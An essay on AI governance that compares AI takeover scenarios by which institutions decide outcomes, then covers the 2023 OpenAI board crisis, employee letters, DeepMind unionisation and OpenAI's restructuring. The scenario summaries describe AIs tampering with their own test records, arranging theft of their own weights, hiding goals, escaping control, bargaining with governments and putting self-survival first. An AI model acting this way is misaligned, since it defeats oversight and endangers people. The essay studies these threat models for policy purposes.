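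In October somebody leaks the memo about Agent-4, as in the original story, but this time the President takes charge. He orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other while the Department of Energy supervises. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, so the results are unclear. The President decides that a model more likely than not to be misaligned can't keep running, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

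He benefits from rivalry because Elara-3 is nearly as capable as Agent-4 and looks more trustworthy, so he can stop Agent-4 without giving up on the race with China. The committee in AI 2027 had no such alternative ready.

But the President's order to shut down Agent-4 comes a few weeks too late. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's computer security, and in early October it let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy then spreads to other computers around the world. The President has full authority to order the shutdown and does so as soon as he has the test results, but the order could have been decisive only before the theft, when he didn't know it was needed.

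Other countries then get a real choice. In November Agent-4 puts itself online for anyone to download and writes to dozens of governments, offering to help them stand up to America. The United States offers them 15% of its AI computing power if they let American inspectors check their datacentres for Agent-4. Its closest allies also get votes on the American Oversight Committee, but only on the most serious decisions, such as those that might give America an overwhelming military advantage. Many countries accept. More than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4, and some of them put it in charge of weapons.

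These governments change the ending because the weapons give Agent-4 something to bargain with. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacentre, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 tells the White House, which sees no better option. The public hears about an arms control treaty but not about the agreement to divide the universe.

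The courts are missing from this story too, and their absence is harder to explain than in AI 2027. The President uses the Defense Production Act to make OpenBrain, the world's leading AI company a month earlier, sell most of its computing power to Elaris. Nobody in the story describes OpenBrain as agreeing to this, and it had a strong motive to ask a judge for an injunction, even if the judge might have refused.

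### Stories that turn on building the AI

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* (2025), a company called OpenEye builds a model called U3, which speeds up the company's research. People can no longer follow U3's reasoning, and it learns to hide its goals. It eventually escapes the company's control, helps start a war between the United States and China, and releases biological weapons. A few people survive under its supervision.

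In the scenario by Clymer, an AI safety researcher, there are many decisions to keep going rather than a single equivalent of the six-to-four vote. Each decision looks reasonable to OpenEye's leaders at the time. Any of them could have been pivotal if it had gone the other way, but nobody at the company knows which is the last one that could change the outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a similar story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, which works out how to protect its goals during training. After Galvanic releases it, Sable steals a copy of itself and earns money online. It then spreads a virus that causes cancer. People need AI to design treatments, so they give Sable more computing power, and everyone eventually dies.

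Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to happen exactly this way. They think a smart enough AI would find some way to win, so it would make little difference if Galvanic's executives noticed a problem after Sable escaped. They think the decision that matters is whether to build such a system at all, and they don't want to leave it to companies. In the last part of the book they call for an international treaty banning the research, which governments would uphold by force if necessary, and ask readers to press their politicians for one. So the book is trying to persuade the public and foreign governments, who do nothing to stop Sable in the story.

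According to Mowshowitz, Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that would convince world leaders to switch to Plan S.

Some accounts have no pivotal decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people slowly lose control as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

### Futures for officials

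The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is for policy-makers, who need to prepare for several outcomes at once. Its five stories differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the best systems. In the slowest, the Plateau, the outcome depends on the leading company's huge training run in 2027.

Before that, the pace of AI depends on many people acting separately. Businesses adopt AI slowly because using it seriously requires customisation, security reviews and staff training. Investors stop paying for huge new training facilities when they see that the promised transformation hasn't arrived. Together they slow AI down, which no single investor or customer could have done. The takeover stories leave these people out, and money for the next model is nearly always available.

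### Who does what

The table compares the six stories, with the Plateau as the one from the Centre for Future Generations. "Decides" means a group makes a choice that the ending depends on, and "presses" means it tries to change events but can't settle them. "Absent" means it does neither, though it may still appear in the story in another role. The coding is our own interpretation, and other readers might reasonably classify some cases differently.

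| Scenario | Who makes the branching choice | Courts | Legislatures | Employees | Public | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Oversight Committee, six to four | Absent | Presses | Presses (leaks the memo) | Presses | Presses |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | American president, with China's leadership | Absent | Absent | Absent | Decides (2028 election) | China decides, others press |
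| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | President, then the AIs | Absent | Presses (passes a testing law) | Presses (leaks the memo) | Presses | Decides (whether to run Agent-4) |
| Clymer | Company leaders, then the AI | Absent | Absent | Presses | Absent | Absent |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Company, then the AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Centre for Future Generations (the Plateau) | Nobody: a training run succeeds or fails | Absent | Presses (too late) | Absent | Presses (too late) | Presses (too late) |

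Courts play no part in any of the six scenarios. This is reasonable where an AI escapes before anybody knows there is something to sue over, as Sable does. It is much less reasonable in the three scenarios where an American president reorganises the AI industry, because each reorganisation gives wealthy companies a reason to sue.

Legislatures don't make the pivotal decisions either. They come closest with the law on testing, which passes only after people have died. Employees never have the final say, though in two of the stories the public knows about Agent-4 only because of them.

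In more than one story, companies also give way easily when a president takes away their lead. OpenBrain loses most of its computing power to Elaris with no sign of resistance, and Plan A's deal goes ahead although its writers expect the companies to oppose it. Only Yudkowsky and Soares give none of the five groups anything to do, which fits their claim that it is too late to act once the AI exists.

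The treatment of foreign governments in *AI 2027* also seems less inevitable when compared with the story of the three companies. In both, foreign leaders are angry and want America to stop. They can only complain in *AI 2027*, but in the three-company story they have a copy of Agent-4 and can decide whether to run it.

Voters decide something only in Plan A, largely because of timing. Plan A's president chooses just after an election, while the committee in AI 2027 votes in October 2027, thirteen months before one. If the memo had leaked in October 2028 instead, the same angry public would have chosen a president within weeks.

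## Why scenario writers put a few insiders at the centre

Courts may be missing from all six stories because they would make no difference, because of the way people write scenarios, or both. If the writers are right about who matters, anyone who wants AI to go well should concentrate on executives and presidents, but if their choice of characters mostly reflects how people write scenarios, doing so may mean ignoring people who could help.

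### Four claims about the world

The claim about speed matters most, because a slow institution is only too slow relative to something else. AI 2027 measures the pace of research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 4 with Agent-3 in March 2027. A court that took two months to hear a case would therefore give the company three months' worth of ordinary research in 2026, but eight months' worth a year later. (The multiplier covers only better methods, which the authors consider about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.)

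This claim would be wrong if automating code did little for research. SE Gyges, a critic of AI 2027, points out that researchers can already queue experiments and write a line of code to stop the ones that fail, and doubts that a better coding model would add much. AI 2027 accepts that there are bottlenecks. It gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, and this only quadruples the pace of research. By August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, AIs were writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the amount of code doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

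The authors are also very unsure of the pace. They have AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything during 2027, but think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace, it would take five years, during which Americans would elect a president and two new Congresses, and the Oversight Committee would have ten months to change its mind instead of two. At the fastest, it would take about ten weeks, and even the committee might not meet in time.

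In *AI 2027*, secrecy means that only a few hundred people know what the best model can do. Max Harms doubts this in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that companies need to release models to attract staff and investors, and that their researchers change jobs and talk at parties. He expects a model like the scenario's Agent-2 to be an open secret, with competitors less than two months behind.

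But people can know that a model exists without knowing how the company trained it or what it has been doing. Kokotajlo asked Lawfare how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if the justices did not know what the AI was doing. He also complained that OpenAI was slow to publish details of an incident in July 2026, when its AI broke out of a test environment and hacked outside systems. Judges and Congress can remedy this ignorance by ordering a company to hand over documents or issuing subpoenas, but someone has to know enough to ask.

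For the committee's decision to be pivotal, a few firms must hold most of the computing power and one of them must have a clear lead. Harms thinks it is very wrong to picture a single front-runner, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are so close together. Kokotajlo replied that the race had turned out closer than he had realised, but that he still expected one company to have a lead of a couple of months within a few years. If Harms is right, a vote to stop at one company leaves the others running, and the decision passes to whoever can stop them all, probably the president. His correction therefore does more to change which insiders matter than to give judges or voters a larger role.

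A large share of the world's computers may also give a smaller advantage than it seems. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make automated research about three times as fast. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a firm with a quarter of the leader's computers would work at half the leader's speed. The firm would keep falling behind, but much more slowly than if speed rose in proportion to computing power.

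The claim that courts and legislatures are too slow is the easiest to refute, because a single timely order or law that stopped a frontier laboratory would be evidence against it. The disputes of 2023 to 2026 provide several tests. Harms believed the claim enough to offer an even bet that Congress would pass no law seriously addressing extinction risks from AI within 30 months, while hoping to lose.

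The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) extends the claim to public consultation. OpenAI's Deep Research tool prepared the document, and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative at Arizona State University, reviewed and edited it. "Responsible innovation" means that developers think ahead, involve the public, question their own aims and change course when they learn something. These practices take time and openness, and the document concludes that they couldn't steer AI at the pace AI 2027 describes. One of its examples is that companies widely ignored a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 experts asked for a pause in large training runs.

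This conclusion assumes the pace of AI 2027, so it isn't evidence that the pace is right. The document also recommends licences for large training runs and an international inspectorate, which slow institutions could set up in advance. The council in the story of the oak can't get an order by Saturday, but one it made last year would stop the tree surgeon immediately.

### How the writers work

The AI 2027 team wrote their story one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025 and asking at each step what was most likely to happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the story away and did it again. Harms thinks this method makes the story unrealistically smooth, because wars, terrorist attacks and criminal chief executives are each too unlikely to include, although something of the kind will probably happen.

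The same method could remove outsiders from a story. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that some outside body, such as a court or a state government, forces the leading company to change course. In every month the most likely outcome is that nobody intervenes, so a writer who follows the most likely path for two years will never include an intervention. Yet the chance of at least one in those 24 months is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. I have no evidence that 5% is right, but even 3% a month would make an intervention slightly more likely than not.

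Tabletop exercises can bring surprises back in, because the players don't control one another. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes one that the AI 2027 team ran for about a dozen people. One person played the President, another the chief of staff, and one man played everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

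The organisers gave each player a character with influence over AI. This is a sensible way to choose a dozen roles, but such an exercise is unlikely to reveal that people outside those roles had influence too. If nobody plays a judge, for example, a company that loses its computers cannot seek an injunction unless the facilitator improvises a court.

In another AI Futures session, China had an unusually competent government that was very worried about AI. The other players, including the laboratories, the safety community and Europe, acted as they expected their characters to act in reality. The AIs won easily. In an earlier session, the American government was the unusually competent and worried one, and humans won easily by agreeing on a pause. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the view that an American president has more leverage than China's leader. In the China game, a power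 struggle also broke out inside an American laboratory, and it became important who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In a real company, that person might well be an engineer.

Other organisations choose similar casts. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, players take the roles of government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, who recommend a response to the president. This cast suits an exercise about advising presidents, but the exercise can't show whether Congress would accept the advice.

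Scenarios can include more than a few insiders. In 2024 the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran five exercises about an authoritarian president, with roles for Congress, judges, state and local governments, the news media and civil society. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* presents these exercises as a model.

Having a role doesn't guarantee influence, though. In *AGI animals wargame*, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played governments, AI laboratories, food companies, funders and campaigners. The campaigners tried mass mobilisation but struggled against political crackdowns, and food shortages and great-power moves repeatedly overrode their efforts. This gives some support to scenario writers' focus on a few insiders. But the campaigners were trying to help animals during an AI race, and a public that wanted to stop the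 race might do better or worse.

### The writers and their readers

Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Lifland is a leading forecaster, and Larsen did safety research and founded an AI policy group. None of the biographies on the AI 2027 site mentions work in a court or a legislature. People tend to write about institutions they know, so these backgrounds may have affected who appears in the scenario, although dozens of experts on AI governance also commented on the drafts.

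Gyges goes further and reads AI 2027 as a version of OpenAI's business plan, in which the government shuts down the company's rivals and gives their computers and staff to OpenAI. One defender answered that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety, and that the authors say they hope none of it happens. Gyges replied that leaving shows Kokotajlo disagreed with the company about something, but doesn't show that he dropped its other assumptions. That is a fair point, but it isn't evidence that anyone wrote the story to help OpenAI, and a story in which the company's AI kills everyone would be poor publicity for it.

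Gyges has a better objection to the remedy. The company survives its crisis because managers listen a little more to the safety researchers, which seems a very weak safeguard against something that could end humanity. On this view, the important decision was the much earlier one to build it.

There is little evidence that the writers chose their characters to please officials. In a discussion on its blog, the AI Futures Project ranked being correct first, reaching a wide audience second, and powerful groups "maybe third". But officials did affect the framing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team writes so much about the race with China because policymakers in Washington already think that way. He added that Richard Ngo, another critic, may be right that this reinforces a harmful narrative, since nobody wins a race if they lose control of the AI. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read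 AI 2027. Asked in an interview whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on.

### If everyone else gets better technology too

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that this doesn't fit with the rest of the story, because a world that can cure cancer and ageing by 2029 should also be able to protect itself much better against a biological attack.

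Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection and quarantine by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together that is a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so these measures would bring the number below one and the outbreak would die out. An AI could design something worse than measles, and Buterin doesn't claim that humans would win outright. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

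If Buterin is right, many more people matter. Somebody has to put filters in buildings and fix software bugs before attackers find them. Cities and countries have to run their own physical security, and ordinary people need AI that is loyal to them and can check what a more persuasive AI is telling them. None of these people could decide the outcome alone, but together they could make a bad decision by the committee survivable. Buterin therefore worries about plans to build one dominant AI and hope that it is aligned.

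He acknowledges that the defences would fail if the leading AI already ran everyone's security, could hack all of it at once, or persuaded people not to bother with them. In AI 2027, the AI wins over the government and the military long before it attacks, so at least the first and last of these look likely. Harms also doubts that a superintelligence in that position would need a biological weapon, so good air filters might not save anyone.

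Buterin says his argument gets stronger the longer AI takes to arrive. If everything important happens within one election cycle, he would settle for protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers from manipulation, because equipping everyone would take too long. So on AI 2027's timeline, he too would rely on a fairly small group.

Harms finds the Oversight Committee plausible but doubts that it would get to make the decision. Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, so it would know that a committee might shut it down, and it would escape from its datacentre first. Countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia might then agree to host it. Partly for this reason, Harms considers the slowdown ending wildly optimistic, and expects governments to be mostly oblivious in 2027.

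### Testing plans against a story

Kokotajlo's main argument for writing scenarios is that they expose bad plans. He calls the method "scenario scrutiny", and told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone spells out in detail what they would involve. He thinks people who expect to muddle through without a plan should also be able to describe how that would happen.

A strict liability law would make AI companies pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, the victims sue and the company has a reason to do better. In the race ending of AI 2027, nobody is left to sue, so the law helps only if the fear of lawsuits changes what OpenBrain does before it is too late. A supporter can explain how the law would change OpenBrain's behaviour or argue that a different kind of disaster is more likely, and either answer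 is more useful than a general claim that liability makes companies careful.

Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go on to war games, in which someone is assigned to break the plan. His example is a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The player commanding the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners discounted this result because they believed the Americans didn't know the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the battle. A scenario writer who leaves out the courts on the assumption that they would never act in time could be making a similar mistake. Having a good lawyer play the courts in a war game would test that assumption.

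One reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that every concrete scenario makes unstated choices about who may decide, who can override them and who will comply without being forced, and wanted writers to state those choices. Kokotajlo has since said he may regret one such choice in Plan A, where almost nothing important happens until America makes its deal with China. He told Lawfare that serious regulation at home should realistically have come first, because it might be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely. In that version, Congress would have to do more than pass a minor transparency law.

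## OpenAI's staff against its board in November 2023, and employee action since

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees save their chief executive's job by protesting. OpenAI's staff did something similar in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, they helped get him reinstated and most of the directors removed within five days. This is the clearest real case of employees deciding who runs a frontier laboratory. It is also awkward for anyone who hopes that employees will restrain a reckless company, because they sided with the executive against the board that was supposed to check him.

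### What the board could do

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and the charity's board kept control of it. Six months before the board dismissed him, Altman told Congress that each director had a legal duty to pursue safe and broadly beneficial AI, and that the main beneficiary was humanity, not the investors. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quotes his testimony.

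OpenAI's board answered only to itself, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* points out. The bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove board members in writing, without a meeting or warning.

OpenAI's board had six members, so four could dismiss the chief executive, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Three were executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The coin-toss measure gives each member about a 31% chance of being decisive. But Altman and Brockman almost certainly would not have voted to dismiss Altman, so the other four had to be unanimous, and any one of them could have blocked the dismissal.

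In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published on Friday 17 November, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with its members, but it gave no examples.

### Five days

Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed. By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the directors agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, also wanted Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

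On Monday the staff published a letter saying they would follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at the outset. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day.

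Sutskever was one of them. His vote could have stopped the dismissal on Friday, but on Monday he couldn't reverse it, because only four directors were left and the other three were a majority.

Those three held out past Monday night. Even Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI account of the week. They gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman returned. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat on the new board. The directors did win some concessions, since Altman and Brockman lost their own seats and Altman accepted an investigation. It concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Since October 2025, dismissing him has required the votes of two thirds of the directors who aren't employees, according to Shopifreaks (2026).

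### Staff, investors or money

The 97% signature rate probably overstates how strongly staff felt, although solidarity is the obvious explanation for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, as saying that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". But once 500 colleagues had signed, refusing was riskier than signing, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Sutskever, who had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", also signed. He testified in a 2026 trial that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), so his signature doesn't show whether he had come to trust Altman.

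Investors had no vote but still had considerable power. Microsoft could withhold the computers that OpenAI's technology ran on, as Fortune (2023) noted that Monday. In *No one person should be trusted here*, Marcus agrees with the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had in effect given Microsoft control in 2019, when it began to rely on that one company for most of its cash and computing power. The venture capital firms were in a worse position, because they couldn't invest in Altman's new team inside Microsoft and their OpenAI stakes might have become worthless. One of them helped draft the staff petition, according to another Fortune article (2023).

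The order of events suggests that investor pressure alone did not make the board give way. Investors were already pressing the board on Saturday, but it still appointed Shear on Sunday. It gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. That threat was so serious largely because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. It isn't clear that either the staff or Microsoft would have won without the other.

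The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. This gave employees a good reason to want him back but a weaker reason to threaten to leave, since those who left for Microsoft would presumably have lost the sale unless Microsoft compensated them. Altman returned, and the sale went ahead.

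The board also weakened its own position. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that the company's approach was a mess, and the directors went through three chief executives in five days. Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of evidence, but the staff saw none of it. Instead, they read in an internal memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with safety. In 2026 Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's resistance to their oversight. If they had told the staff this on the Friday, some of the 747 might not have signed, and the board could have resisted, say, 400 signatures much more easily.

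According to the staff's letter, the directors had replied that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. They could have acted on that belief, since nobody had the legal power to make them resign. But the staff could leave, and most of the research would then have carried on inside Microsoft, where the charity had no authority. Although no single signature mattered, this gave the staff decisive leverage as a group.

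### Why the threat worked

Normally, someone who resigns on principle loses her salary, and the company hires somebody else. But replacing 700 people who knew how to build OpenAI's models would have taken at least months, and the board had only days to respond, which was also too little time to win over waverers. Microsoft's offer meant that employees could keep their colleagues and much of their project, so they had little to lose by leaving and the board had to believe their threat. The signatories also agreed on a demand that the directors could meet in an afternoon.

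Employees who want a company to slow down would find these conditions much harder to meet. Microsoft offered 770 jobs because it wanted the research to continue, and it is hard to see who would make the same offer to people who wanted it to stop. Worried staff can leave for a company they trust more, or start one, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, but this may just add another competitor.

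Their finances also gave them a reason to favour speed. The three outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, while many of the people who forced them out stood to gain from the share sale. OpenAI had anticipated this conflict. *Not for Private Gain* quotes its 2019 promise that every employee would sign an agreement putting the charity's principles first, even at the expense of their own stake. Nobody enforced such an agreement that week, and the letter's signatories would have denied breaking it, since they accused the directors of harming the mission.

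The board had told the 747 employees that safety wasn't the issue, so it would be unfair to conclude that they were rejecting caution. Employees use their leverage to get what they want, and what they want depends a lot on what they know.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic's figures give some idea of how long scarce skills will protect employees. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company attributed over 90% of its September code contributions to its AI model Claude. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

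A walkout in August 2026 would have been very damaging because people still led most of the research and supervised the part that Claude led. Employees would have had almost no leverage left if it had come from writing code. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that employees' remaining leverage may not last. At OpenBrain in June 2027, losing every human researcher would only halve the pace of research, so a month's strike would set the company back about two weeks, which it could wait out if it had a two-month lead.

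A job offer elsewhere also gives staff much less leverage if AI does the research. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could have taken much of the company's knowledge with them to Microsoft. If AI does the research, most of that knowledge and ability is in the model and the datacentres, which stay behind when people leave. A rival whose own AI does research also has less reason to hire 700 human researchers.

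People will still be able to resign in a day, but the AI can keep working while the executives negotiate, so waiting hurts the company less. Agreement on one demand may be the condition most likely to persist, because the few people who still matter will agree more easily than 770 did. They will also be easier to buy off, or to screen out as OpenBrain does with its security clearances.

Two Google DeepMind employees told Steinhorn (2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*) that they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. Sofia Liguori, a former colleague who supported the union, argued that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people to maintain them continuously and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". She added that no strike was close.

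### Letters about secrecy and war

Employees have won against their own executives before. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Several resigned, and Google abandoned the contract. Current and former employees say layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their position (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

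In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They wanted to raise concerns about AI risks without breaching confidentiality agreements. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details of what worried them, although people under such agreements could hardly have given many. Thirteen people were too few to threaten a laboratory with mass resignation, but like anonymous leakers, they could give outsiders a reason to ask questions.

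The letter didn't end the problem across the industry. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. She also published her employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Google then said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026), and Steinhorn reports that it is considering changes to current employees' contracts too. One resignation and some bad publicity won a concession within weeks, but it was an easy one for Google to make, and the military contracts stayed in place.

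Hundreds of signatures had not stopped those contracts. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked their leaders to refuse the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

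The signatories understood that the Pentagon could buy from several companies, so a refusal by one would only send it to another. But they had no way to make both Google and OpenAI refuse. The letter began with about 200 names and reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI several thousand, so about one employee in 200 signed, compared with 97% at OpenAI in 2023. (Most Alphabet staff don't work on AI, so this understates the support among people who do.) The signatories expressed a hope but made no threats. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits.

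In April, with Google close to a Pentagon deal, more than 560 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The signatories included over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that on a classified network, cut off from the public internet, the company's AI could be used harmfully without employees finding out. The letter drew more than 600 signatures, but Google signed the deal and let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". By early May, OpenAI had a similar agreement.

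*More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports on a letter from late 2025 warning that the company's AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. Amazon has more than a million employees, so this letter also had too few signatories to stop the company's work by quitting.

### A union at DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, which would have represented about 1,000 people. The organisers wanted Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI and to restore a pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

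The CWU reported that 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid. The staff as a whole had not voted, so this figure doesn't show the same level of staff support as at OpenAI in 2023. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

As of 1 December, about 1,200 London employees were soon to hold a formal vote. The unions will win if more people vote yes than no. Even if they win, they may not get to discuss the contracts they care about, because DeepMind's lawyers argue that the law covers bargaining over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over what people build. The organisers would then have to rely on a strike, or on the company's fear of losing people it can't easily replace.

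Parliament has helped organisers a little. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Legislators can strengthen employees' position in advance without passing any law about AI.

### Asking for a slowdown

One large employee letter asked for caution about AI itself. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that society could slow it down if it needed more time. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories included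 OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Willison counted 1,324 names by early August.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. It got a friendlier reception than the letters about military work because it required nothing of either company alone, and nobody threatened to quit if the government did nothing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the executives were in much the same position as their staff, because no single laboratory could risk slowing down by itself. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

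In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were still calling on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). If all 1,324 signatories had threatened to stop work until their companies agreed on one, they would have had skills that were still scarce and a demand the executives could meet, but not the job offers from Microsoft that OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

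In April 2025, some former OpenAI employees helped write *Not for Private Gain*, a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already had legal authority over OpenAI's charity.

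## OpenAI's restructuring: state attorneys general and a private lawsuit

Unlike the former employees, the two attorneys general could take OpenAI to court on behalf of its charity. A charity has no owners to sue if its directors give its assets away, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or scattered to hire a lawyer. American states therefore give the job of suing to the attorney general.

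Delaware had this authority because OpenAI incorporated there as a nonprofit. The state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, elect the attorney general who represents those beneficiaries.

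California's authority comes from a law on charitable trustees, which the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to the California office that a petition against the company had raised questions about the scope of that authority and which of the two states' laws applied. In a lawsuit, a court might have had to decide both questions.

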